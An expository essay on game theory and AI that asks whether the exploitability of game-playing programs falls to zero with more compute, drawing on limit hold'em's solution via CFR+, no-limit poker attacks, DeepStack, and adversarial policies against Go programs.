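# Whether the Exploitability of Learned Agents Vanishes with Enough Compute

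## What exploitability is, and what more compute could change

In game theory, a strategy's exploitability is the amount it loses, compared with perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. People who build game-playing programs use it to measure worst-case strength. A rating or match record shows only how a program does against the opponents it has faced, so a program can score very well and still have a weakness that the right opponent can use to win almost every time.

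The evidence on whether such weaknesses go away is mixed. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes a program for two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, that is so close to perfect that a human lifetime of hands would not reveal the difference. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a trained opponent that loses to human amateurs but beat a superhuman Go program in more than 97% of games. One could therefore believe either that exploitability vanishes with enough computing power ("compute"), or that programs built on neural networks never get rid of it. The answer matters outside games because developers of general AI systems also try to remove weaknesses by training on attacks, and it would be useful to know whether that work ever ends.

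### Strategies, best responses and a worked example

The definitions come from two-player zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Two-player poker and Go are both examples. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) describes Go as a game with deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, for winning or losing.

A strategy gives a probability for each available move in every situation a player could face. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, so one situation covers all the deals that the player cannot tell apart. The best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that scores highest against it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which nobody gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, called the value of the game. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy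 averages at least this value against any opponent.

Exploitability is the shortfall from that guarantee:

exploitability(π) = v* − u(π, b(π))

Here π is the agent's strategy, b(π) is the best response to it, u is the agent's average payoff when π plays against b(π), and v* is the value of the game for the agent. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when π guarantees v*. When the two seats differ (in poker, for example, the dealer has an advantage), researchers usually compute the shortfall for each seat and take the average, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) do in *Approximate Exploitability*. The value for one seat is minus the value for the other, so the two cancel, and the average is half of what two best responses win in total, one in each seat. Researchers can therefore compute it without knowing the value of the game.

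In rock-paper-scissors played for one point a game, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time, and the value is zero. If a player instead chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, an opponent who always plays paper beats rock, loses to scissors and draws with paper, for an average gain of 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. Always playing rock would gain 0.30 − 0.30 = 0, and always playing scissors would lose 0.10. Paper is therefore the best response, and the player's exploitability is 0 − (−0.10) = 0.10 per game.

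An ordinary match record may not reveal how exploitable a player is. Against an equilibrium opponent, the rock-heavy player breaks even, just as a perfect player would. A record can even rank an exploitable player above a perfect one. In a club whose members choose scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, a newcomer who always plays rock earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game, while a perfect player earns nothing. But the newcomer would lose every game to an opponent who always plays paper, so always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the highest the game allows.

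Real programs show the same gap. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. The agent lost 0.72 units per game against a nearly perfect opponent, but a best response would have won about 2.4 units per game from it, slightly more than from a player choosing moves at random. In a digital card game for AI competitions, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents that are closely matched head to head and finds them 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though with only one such training run per agent. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general reason for this gap. Tests against fixed opponents can reward an agent for exploiting those opponents' particular mistakes, and the habits that do so may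 themselves be exploitable.

### How the programs learn and choose their moves

Most of the programs in this debate learn by self-play, improving through games against copies of themselves. In KataGo, the Go program that Wang and colleagues attacked, training shifts the program towards the moves that did well, and the improved version then plays itself again. This should help remove weaknesses, because a copy loses when its opponent exploits a flaw in its play. Idealised forms of self-play, in which each player learns to beat the average of all past opponents, provably converge to a Nash equilibrium. Less careful forms can go in circles, learning paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. In a large game, self-play also trains only on the positions that copies of the same program reach when they play each other.

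Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, few enough for a tabular method, which stores a separate entry for each. Go has roughly 10^170, so a Go program has to use a function approximator, a model with a limited number of parameters that estimates good moves and likely outcomes for positions it has never stored. KataGo uses a neural network with a policy output, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Training adjusts the policy towards the moves that a deeper search rated best, and the value towards the actual result of the game. Because the same parameters are used for every position, what the network learns from one carries over to others. Strong play depends on this generalization, but it can also produce a confident and badly wrong estimate for an unfamiliar position.

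The deeper search is a tree search, which the program also runs during play. From the current position, it follows moves that the policy output favours and that have looked good so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the estimate to update its evaluation of every move on the line. It repeats this process, then generally plays the move it has explored most. Each position examined is a visit, so visits per move measure how much compute the program uses during play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play by a recent KataGo network at 64 visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

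### Why a trained adversary gives only a lower bound

In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response by searching the whole game tree. Go's tree is too large for that, so researchers train an adversary, an agent trained only to beat one particular victim. Once the victim stops changing, it is part of the environment, and learning to beat it is an ordinary single-player learning problem.

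A trained adversary gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, because a best response would do at least as well. If the adversary fails to win, the victim may be sound, but the adversary may also have had too little training or started from a point where it could learn nothing.

Timbers and colleagues measured how loose the bound can be by attacking simple players whose exact weaknesses they knew. In a simplified hold'em game, a player who always calls can lose at most 2.33 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game, adding both seats together. Their learned adversary won 1.61 of that, while an older attack with hand-written poker rules won 2.31. Against a player who moves at random, the learned adversary did better, winning 8.71 of a possible 8.80, while the hand-written attack won only 5.69. So one attack can miss about a third of a weakness that another exploits almost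 fully.

In their chess experiment, the adversary beat an early version of a chess agent but found no way to beat versions with at least twice as much training. The agent was still not especially strong, as it could not beat the ordinary chess engine Stockfish above the fifth difficulty level. Timbers and colleagues attribute the failure to the adversary, which never won a game against the later versions and so never received a signal to learn from. When attacks succeed less often against a series of stronger programs, win rates alone do not show whether the programs are becoming less exploitable or the attacks are falling behind.

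A poker program can be exploitable by only a few thousandths of a bet per hand, but in games with only wins and losses, one flaw can make a program fully exploitable. If a Go program always answers the same position with the same move, and some sequence of play leads it into an avoidable loss, the best response wins every game by repeating that sequence. As Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess program with one such flaw is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. For chess and Go, they suggest looking at how much training an adversary needs to find the flaw, which does distinguish the two programs.

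### Four things "enough compute" can mean

People who disagree about whether enough compute removes exploitability are sometimes talking about different purchases.

One way more compute could eliminate exploitability is by solving the game outright. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that finite two-player zero-sum games without hidden information are solvable, and John von Neumann's more general theorem followed in 1928. In principle, a game like chess can be solved by labelling the final positions as won, lost or drawn, then working backwards, giving each earlier position the best label that the player to move can reach. Both sides of the debate can therefore accept that exploitability goes to zero in any finite game with unlimited compute. Solving a game is much harder than beating the best humans, as Bowling and colleagues stress. A computer program won a world championship in checkers long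 before anyone solved the game in 2007. The theorem doesn't make solving Go practical, since Go has over 150 orders of magnitude more decision points than limit hold'em. The dispute is over how fast the exploitability of bounded agents falls as compute grows, and whether it levels off above zero at any amount of compute that somebody could actually use.

Developers can also use more compute for training, by running more games or using a larger network. They do this once, before any attacker plays against the program.

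Compute can also go into search, with more visits before each move. The program repeats this search on every turn, in the hope that looking further ahead will correct a wrong initial evaluation. Tseng and colleagues propose a test that gives the victim more and more visits and compares how quickly its win rate rises against the adversary and against a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If the win rate rises much more slowly against the adversary, extra search helps less with the weakness than with ordinary play.

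Finally, "enough" can mean enough that finding an exploit takes more compute than the attacker has, even if an exploit always exists. The natural measure is the attacker's compute share, which is the compute needed to train a successful adversary divided by the compute used to train the victim. Tseng and colleagues define a version in which the adversary may not use more compute per move than the victim. If success means winning half the games, the share cannot exceed 1, because an attacker could always repeat the victim's training and break even. Experiments can only give an upper bound on the share, because an untried attack might need less compute.

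The compute needed for an attack can change even when its share of the training compute does not. If a program takes ten times as much compute to train and ten times as much to attack, the share is the same, but an attacker with a fixed budget may no longer be able to carry out the attack. An attacker whose budget grows along with the developer's is no worse off.

### A shrinking debt or a permanent feature

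On one view, exploitability shrinks as compute grows, because every weakness is an error about some set of positions and training removes errors. Perfect strategies exist in all these games, so training has something to converge to, and in limit hold'em a program has come very close. Self-play finds the easy exploits first, so those that remain should be rarer and harder to find, and any new one that someone discovers becomes training data. On this account, a superhuman program that loses to a simple trick has not finished training, and the loss is weak evidence about how it would perform with ten or a thousand times the compute. Wang and colleagues, whose attack is the best-known evidence against this view, themselves thought it plausible that much more training against such attacks could make KataGo computationally infeasible to exploit. People who hold this view should expect the attacker's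 compute share to rise as training grows.

The opposing view is that the training method inevitably leaves gaps. A network with a limited number of parameters cannot store the right answer for 10^170 decision points, so it has to generalise, and somewhere it will generalise wrongly. More training lowers the average error over the positions that training visits, but an adversary can seek out positions to which that average does not apply. The developer has to close every gap, whereas the attacker needs to find only one, against a fixed victim, and can ignore every part of the game that does not lead there. Wang and colleagues take it as given that a Go program must have weak spots, since optimal play is out of reach, and leave open only how hard they are to find. The strong form of this position adds that a bigger network or a longer training run moves the gaps around and closes those already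 pointed out, but an attacker using a small fraction of the developer's compute will keep finding others.

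## Limit hold'em poker: exploitability driven almost to zero

Heads-up limit hold'em is the best evidence that exploitability shrinks as compute grows. Researchers could measure exactly how much a program for the game would lose to a best response, and between 2007 and 2014 they reduced that loss from about 300 thousandths of a big blind per hand to less than one thousandth.

Heads-up (two-player) limit hold'em has fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards are then dealt face up in stages (three, then one, then one), with a round of betting before the first stage and after each stage. A player facing a bet can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise. Bets are one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two.

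Two-player limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively. It has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, which Bowling and colleagues cut to 1.38 × 10^13 by merging those that differ only by a swap of suits. Checkers has more positions, yet a computer solved it first, because hidden cards make a game much harder to solve for its size. A program can work backwards through checkers but not through poker, because whether to call a bet depends on which hands the opponent bets with, and that depends on how often the player calls. Good play also needs some randomness, since an opponent learns to stop calling the bets of a player who never bluffs. In 1997 Koller and Pfeffer wrote that nobody was close to solving full-scale poker and that probably nobody ever would.

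### Counterfactual regret minimisation

The method that proved them wrong grew out of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a form of self-play introduced in 2007 by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The computer stores two strategies as tables, with an entry for every action at every decision point, and improves them against each other over many iterations. Earlier exact methods needed memory that grew with the square of the number of decision points. CFR's memory grows only in proportion to that number, which mattered a great deal because memory usually ran out first.

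"Regret" is the amount by which some action would have scored better than what the player actually did. One iteration goes like this:

1. At each decision point, the algorithm works out the expected payoff of every available action, assuming that both players follow their current strategies afterwards.
2. It subtracts the expected payoff of the player's current mix of actions. It then multiplies the difference by the probability that the cards and the opponent's play would lead to this point if the player were trying to get there. The result is the counterfactual regret.
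3. It adds this regret to a running total for the action.
4. It sets the player's next strategy by regret matching, which gives each action a probability in proportion to its total, counting negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, all actions become equally likely.

If R(a) is the running total for action a and R⁺(a) is the larger of R(a) and zero, the next probability of a is R⁺(a) divided by the sum of R⁺ over all actions.

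Suppose a player faces a bet, and the regret totals are −4 for folding, +3 for calling and +1 for raising. Only calling and raising have positive totals, so the player calls three quarters of the time and raises one quarter. On this iteration, folding is worth −1, calling 0 and raising +2 (these values include the weighting from step 2). The current mix is worth 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The regrets are −1.5 for folding, −0.5 for calling and +1.5 for raising, so the totals become −5.5, +2.5 and +2.5. On the next iteration, the player calls half the time and raises half the time.

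The strategies can keep cycling, so CFR outputs their average. At each decision point, this average gives more weight to iterations in which the player was more likely to get there.

Low regret implies low exploitability. Suppose that over all the iterations the first player averaged w per game, so the second averaged −w, and that each player's average regret is at most ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than w + ε per game, so a best response to the second player's average strategy earns at most w + ε. By the same argument, a best response to the first player's average strategy earns at most −w + ε. Together the two best responses earn at most 2ε, so exploitability, averaged over the two seats, is at most ε.

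It remains to show that regret does fall. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is no larger than the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points, so it is enough to reduce each one separately. Regret matching does this, and gives the bound

average regret ≤ Δ · N · √A / √T

where Δ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs, N is the number of the player's decision points, A is the largest number of actions at any of them, and T is the number of iterations. Four times as many iterations halve the bound.

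This guarantees that exploitability goes to zero, but it is a very poor guide to how long that takes. For limit hold'em, the general bound requires more than 10^30 iterations to guarantee exploitability of a thousandth of a big blind, though Zinkevich and colleagues also give a tighter bound for poker. The actual solution took 1,579 iterations. The theory therefore shows that exploitability shrinks, but the evidence that it shrinks fast enough to be practical comes from running the algorithm.

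### What CFR+ changed

Oskari Tammelin, whom *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes as a hobbyist, developed CFR+, the version of CFR that solved the game. His paper *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014) reported that it typically needed at most a tenth of the computing time of earlier methods.

The most important change is that CFR+ never lets a running total fall below zero. In the example above, it would have stored 0 for folding where CFR had −4. If the opponent now starts betting only with very strong hands, so that folding beats the current mix by 2 on every iteration, CFR takes three iterations to bring the total for folding from −5.5 to above zero. The player keeps calling and raising meanwhile. CFR+ has a positive total after one iteration and starts folding on the next.

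Tammelin, Burch and colleagues list three other changes in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*. CFR+ goes through the entire game on every iteration, whereas most versions of CFR sample parts of it. It updates the two players in turn. It gives later iterations more weight in the average, so the hundredth counts a hundred times as much as the first.

These changes do not improve the worst-case bound, which still shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, but CFR+ converges much faster in practice. On random games with a thousand options per player, CFR needed 510 iterations to bring exploitability down to 0.001, while CFR+ needed 83. CFR+ reached 0.0001 in 331 iterations, and CFR had not reached it after 10,000. Tammelin and colleagues partly explain the difference by proving that the new rule keeps up when the best action changes from time to time, which ordinary regret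 matching may not do.

Algorithms have kept improving since then. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced variants that beat CFR+ by giving less weight to early iterations, and *GPU-CFR* (2026) reports an 80-fold speed-up from compiling the game to run on graphics processors. How much compute is enough therefore depends on the algorithm, and a better algorithm can help as much as a much bigger computer.

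### The 2015 solution

Bowling and colleagues ran CFR+ for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, which came to 900 core-years. One pass through the game took about an hour. They called the resulting program Cepheus.

Storage was as much of an obstacle as time. Storing the values as ordinary four-byte numbers would have taken 262 terabytes. The team rounded the values to whole numbers, sorted the cards so that similar situations were next to each other, and compressed the result to 10.9 terabytes. They split the game into 110,565 pieces and spread them over the machines' disks. Each machine decompressed a piece, updated it and compressed it again.

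If the values in the table are rounded too coarsely, exploitability cannot fall below a certain level. Tammelin and colleagues tested eleven levels of precision on Rhode Island hold'em, a smaller research game, and at four of them exploitability did not fall to a thousandth of a big blind within 2,000 iterations.

Poker researchers measure exploitability in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g), or thousandths of a big blind per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, and professionals hope to win about 50 mbb/g from a weaker opponent. Cepheus's exploitability fell as the computation went on, reaching 0.986 mbb/g after 1,579 iterations. That figure is for the current strategy, which with CFR+ usually approaches equilibrium without averaging. The team also computed the average strategy but discarded it because it was more exploitable. The run also narrowed the value of the game for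 the dealer to between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, assuming perfect play on both sides.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play would not be enough to show with 95% confidence that Cepheus, which can still lose 0.986 mbb/g, is imperfect. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that lifetime has a standard deviation of about 5/√61,000,000 = 0.00064 big blinds per hand. To be 95% confident that the program is imperfect, an observer would need to see an edge of 1.64 times that, or about 1.05 mbb/g. Cepheus's exploitability is just below this threshold. A player who used the best response to Cepheus and never made a mistake would expect to finish about 60,000 big blinds ahead, with a standard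 deviation of 39,000, and would still have more than a one in twenty chance of finishing behind.

The threshold depends on how long people live. A computer that played ten times as many hands with the same best response would almost certainly detect the edge, though it would be only a thousandth of a bet.

### How exploitable the earlier programs were

Until 2011 nobody knew how exploitable any serious limit hold'em program was, because the obvious way to compute a best response was to visit every state of the game, which would take ten years at three billion states a second. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) found a way to compute it exactly in 76 days of processor time, or about a day on 72 processors.

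Most of the speedup came from reorganising the search around what both players can see (the shared cards and the bets). For each such public situation, the program looks up once how likely the opponent is to have reached it with each hand, then reuses those probabilities for all of the best responder's possible hands (up to 1,326). Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster. Ranking the hands by strength made the comparisons at the end of each deal 7.7 times faster, and merging equivalent suits made the game tree 21.5 times smaller.

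The programs turned out to be much weaker than their results suggested. Seven entrants in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition had exploitabilities between 135 and 422 mbb/g. The least exploitable of them played the eventual winner almost to a draw, losing by about 3 mbb/g, although the winner was more than twice as exploitable. Once Cepheus existed, Bowling and colleagues could also play a series of University of Alberta programs against a nearly perfect opponent. Their losses, accurate to about 3 mbb/g, appear here beside their exact exploitability:

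| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in a 2008 match, yet a best response would have won 235 mbb/g against it, almost a third of what it would have won against a player who folds every hand. Poker programs were once much like today's Go programs, able to beat experts but still badly exploitable, and later poker programs no longer had this weakness. People who believe that exploitability shrinks with more compute can reasonably cite this history.

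The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than the 2008 programs did and would have looked like an improvement in ordinary matches, but its exploitability had jumped to 441 mbb/g. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed a more detailed model of the game but gave up any guarantee about the worst case.

Computing a best response requires the program's complete strategy, and Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without that knowledge could win at as high a rate as the best response does.

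### When more compute made programs worse

All programs before Cepheus relied on abstraction, which means solving a simplified model of the game and using the solution in the real one. A typical model groups hands of similar strength, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. As computers and algorithms improved, teams solved larger models with finer groups and assumed that this would make their programs less exploitable.

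Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, showed that this assumption can fail. They used Leduc hold'em, the toy game with two kings, two queens and two jacks, where they could compute everything exactly. In one model, both players could tell a king from the other cards but could not tell a queen from a jack. The solution had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a bet per hand in the real game. When both players could tell all three ranks apart, exploitability rose to 360 thousandths.

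A simplified version of one of their examples shows how this happens. A player chooses A or B, and the opponent chooses c or d. A scores 8 against c and 0 against d, while B scores 5 against c and 6 against d. Suppose the first model contains only B and c. Its solution is to play B, which guarantees at least 5 in the real game, close to the best possible guarantee of 5.33. Refining the model by adding A changes the solution to A, because A scores more against c, the opponent's only option in the model. The player has learned to exploit a restriction that exists only in the model, and a real opponent answers with d and holds the player to 0.

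Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's model of the game cannot make the resulting strategy more exploitable if the model does not restrict the opponent. In Leduc hold'em with an unrestricted opponent, a player who could not tell the private cards apart had an exploitability of 219. Exploitability fell to 69 when the player could tell kings from the other cards, and to 55 when the player could tell all three ranks apart.

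Johanson and colleagues tested four ways of grouping hands in full limit hold'em. In all four, larger models gave less exploitable programs, with diminishing returns. But they also found a kind of overfitting. As CFR ran longer on a fixed model, exploitability within the model kept falling, while exploitability in the real game fell at first and then slowly rose.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, measured this and found a fix. With a model of 57 million decision points, CFR's exploitability fell to 277 mbb/g after 45 minutes, then rose to 305 by the end. Their alternative, CFR-BR, restricts the player to the model but lets the opponent play best responses from the full game (for most of each hand, and on a sample of the possible cards, to save time). With the same model, CFR-BR lowered exploitability to 93 mbb/g, where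 it roughly levelled off. A better way of grouping the hands, in a model of nearly the same size, lowered it to 61. In the largest model, with 5.8 billion decision points, CFR-BR reached 41, compared with 104 for ordinary CFR.

The less exploitable strategies lost to the ordinary CFR strategies from the same models by roughly 17 to 26 mbb/g, so a developer who chose between them by playing a match would have picked the more exploitable one.

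More iterations on a limited model increased exploitability. Training against the right opponent reduced it a lot, but only down to a floor that depended on how much detail the model could represent. These results don't fit the simplest version of the shrinking-debt view, in which any extra compute helps.

### What carries over to learned agents

The obvious difference between Cepheus and a program like KataGo is that Cepheus uses a table instead of a neural network. Correcting one table entry does not change another, and the proof of convergence depends on being able to reduce the regret at each decision point separately. A network shares parameters across positions, so correcting its output for one can change its output for others. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the table with a network, which added a term to the regret bound for the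 network's error that more iterations do not remove.

Each of the 1,579 iterations of CFR+ also covered the whole game, including lines that neither player would currently choose, which is a good way to find weaknesses. Suppose the first player has a bad answer to an odd raise that the second player never makes. CFR+ still improves the second player's play after that raise, because the weighting in step 2 leaves out the player's own choices. As that play improves, the expected payoff of the raise increases. Eventually the running total for the raise becomes positive, the second player starts making it, and the first player has to learn the right answer. Self-play in Go lacks this safeguard. If the copies never play a strange line, the only estimate of its value comes from the same network whose estimate may be wrong.

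Each iteration can cover just part of the game. Zinkevich and colleagues sampled the cards at random and came within 13 mbb/g of equilibrium in their simplified game after visiting each game state fewer than 2.5 times on average. Their sampling would eventually have reached every part of that game, but no amount of sampling will cover Go's 10^170 decision points.

Fixed bets kept the game small enough for this computation, since a player never has more than three options. They also made it possible to compute an exact best response, so Cepheus's figure of 0.986 mbb/g covers every possible attack, including those nobody has tried. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose the size of their bets, an exact best response is out of reach and researchers have only lower bounds on exploitability, as *DeepStack* (2017) acknowledges.

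Rare mistakes also do less damage in poker than in Go, because an opponent cannot choose which cards are dealt. Cepheus loses little on average if it misplays some rare combination of cards, whereas an opponent in Go can steer every game towards a known flaw.

The exact best response took 76 processor-days to compute, while the solution took 900 core-years, over 4,000 times as much (the ratio is rough because the hardware differed). By that comparison, attacking Cepheus takes very little compute, but the attacker wins almost nothing. The size of the loss is therefore a better measure of progress in poker than the attacker's share of compute.

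Two lessons from limit hold'em could also hold for neural networks, since they do not depend on storing the strategy in a table. Beating experts while remaining very exploitable can be a temporary stage, at least in a game of this size. Training against a best response can also remove weaknesses that ordinary self-play leaves in place or makes worse.

The final drop to almost zero probably does not carry over to Go. Poker programs that used simplified models of the game improved slowly. Under CFR-BR, with hands grouped in similar ways, a model a hundred times larger lowered exploitability only from 61 to 41 mbb/g. Exploitability fell below 1 mbb/g only when the table included every decision point in the game. A Go network will always be a simplified model, so the poker programs most like it are those from before 2014, whose exploitability was still falling but was far from zero.

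## Larger games: no-limit poker, StarCraft and training against populations

No-limit poker, StarCraft and Go are too large for researchers to compute an exact best response, so they have only the lower bounds on exploitability that attacks provide. In no-limit poker, a simple attack showed that leading programs of 2016 were far more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Later agents have resisted attacks better, partly because their developers trained them on a much wider range of situations or opponents, but it is hard to tell how exploitable they still are.

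### Local best response in no-limit poker

Heads-up no-limit hold'em uses the same cards and betting rounds as limit hold'em, but players choose how much to bet, up to all their chips. This raises the number of decision points from about 10^14 to more than 10^160. The leading programs of 2016 used abstraction, as limit programs had before Cepheus, but their models left out most bet sizes in addition to grouping similar hands. When an opponent bet an amount that wasn't in the model, the program treated it as a similar amount that was.

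Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap attack on such programs called local best response. It needs access to the program's strategy but no training. It plays ordinary hands of poker as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the opponent, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the probability that the program would take this action with those cards, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
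3. On its own turn, it estimates the value of each action, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.
4. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if every value is negative.

If there is no bet to call, the estimated value of betting an amount a is

value(a) = f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a]

where P is the pot, f is the probability that the opponent folds, and w is the probability of winning against the hands that do not fold. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and the attacker would win 55% of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is then worth 5.5. If a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 40% of the time, and the attacker beats the remaining hands 45% of the time, the bet is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 20 − 0.55 × 10) = 6.1, so the attacker bets.

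The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb/g with 56 bet sizes available, first when it could bet from the start and then when it only checked or called until the last two rounds:

| Program | Betting from the first round | Betting only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

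Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, less than a quarter of the worst-case loss of any of the four programs. Slumbot and Act1 had come second and third in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, where the top three finished within a few hundredths of a big blind of each other. Act1 lost to Slumbot there but was less exploitable.

Most of Hyperborean's losses came from grouping hands. Using only pot-sized and all-in bets, the attack won about 4,000 mbb/g from each version of Hyperborean. Both sizes were in Hyperborean's model, so it didn't have to translate them.

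The two columns also show how much a lower bound depends on the details of the attack. An attacker who bets early often makes the opponent fold before there is much money in the pot. When the attacker bets from the start, Hyperborean 2013 looks less exploitable than a player who always folds, but it looks almost seven times more exploitable when the attacker waits.

### DeepStack, and why a failed attack is weak evidence

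Lisý and Bowling also attacked a program that did not group hands but whose model of the game included only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and go all-in. Local best response lost 536 mbb/g when limited to those four actions. The program was still exploitable in the four-action game, which was small enough to compute an exact best response that won 90 mbb/g. When local best response could use other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/g.

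The best-known success in no-limit poker is the program in *DeepStack*, which has no stored strategy for the whole game. Each time it acts, it runs a version of counterfactual regret minimisation from the actual situation, looks ahead to the end of the betting round, and uses a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth after that. Because it starts from the actual situation, it never has to treat an opponent's bet as if it were a different size. It beat 33 professional players by an average of 486 mbb/g over 44,852 hands.

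Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four settings the developers reported, by 383 to 775 mbb/g. It lost the most with the bet sizes and timing that had won it 2,403 mbb/g against the four-action program, so DeepStack lacks the weakness that made earlier programs exploitable.

DeepStack may have other weaknesses. Local best response plans a single action and assumes that the betting then stops, so it cannot plan an exploit that takes several bets. Against the four-action program, it therefore missed a known exploit and lost heavily. DeepStack's developers acknowledge that their tests do not prove it flawless. The professionals played at most 3,000 hands each, which left them little opportunity to find a subtle weakness.

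DeepStack also comes with a theorem. If the network's estimates have an error below ε and the program runs T iterations before each action, its exploitability is below

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. As in Brown and colleagues' bound for networks, more iterations do not remove the network's error. The version that played the professionals did not even have this guarantee, because to save time it considered only a few bet sizes when looking ahead.

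The network's training data probably helped. The developers used over 175 core-years to solve ten million random situations after the fourth shared card. They included combinations of hands that good players would rarely have, because the program might have to evaluate them while calculating. Self-play would rarely have produced these combinations.

### Learned best responses

Local best response uses hand-written poker rules, so it cannot attack a Go program. Timbers and colleagues replaced those rules with a neural network and a tree search, and trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. In Go, they attacked their own version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program for board games. Even without search, this version won every game against two older Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go.

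The adversary learned to beat the target reliably. It took significantly longer to find an exploit when the target used more search, but it found one at every setting.

The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, which ended the game while the target's network was still predicting a certain win. Human players would have removed the adversary's dead stones and agreed that the target had won, but the scoring rules used by most Go software left them on the board, so the adversary won. Timbers and colleagues call this a caveat to their result. Their best guess is that the target had seen such boards only at the start of its self-play and had since forgotten that passing there loses. If so, further training had reopened a gap because strong copies of the program never tested it.

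Learning an attack takes much longer than calculating one exactly, where an exact calculation is possible. In Leduc poker, learning an attack took 150 seconds, while computing the exact best response took 30 millionths of a second. For the board games, each experiment used 68 of Google's machine-learning chips for a day.

A less compute-intensive alternative is to search for individual positions that an agent handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) does this for TiZero, an agent that plays simulated football. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells and searches across ball positions for situations in which TiZero does much worse than a reference agent would. It finds varied failures, including some that involve the offside rule.

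### Double oracle and PSRO

Once an attack has found a weakness, the obvious next step is to train against it. But a player who learns to beat one adversary may become vulnerable to another, and can end up going in circles as careless self-play does. The double oracle algorithm avoids this by keeping every strategy found so far:

1. Give each player a small set of strategies, perhaps just one.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the restricted game, in which the players may use only strategies from their sets. The result is usually a random mix of several.
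3. Find each player's best response to the other's mix, choosing from all strategies in the full game.
4. If neither best response improves on the current mix, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the sets and go back to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both players start with only rock. The best response is paper, so both add it. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is always to play paper. The best response to that is scissors, so both add scissors. Once both players have all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No strategy does better against this mix, so the algorithm stops.

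It must stop in any finite game, because every round either adds a new strategy to at least one set or produces best responses that are both already in the sets. In the second case, neither player can gain by switching, so the current mix is an equilibrium of the full game.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended this loop to neural networks. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), fills in the payoffs for step 2 by having the networks play each other. In step 3, it trains a new network against opponents drawn from the current mix. Ordinary self-play is the special case in which the new network trains only against the latest opponent.

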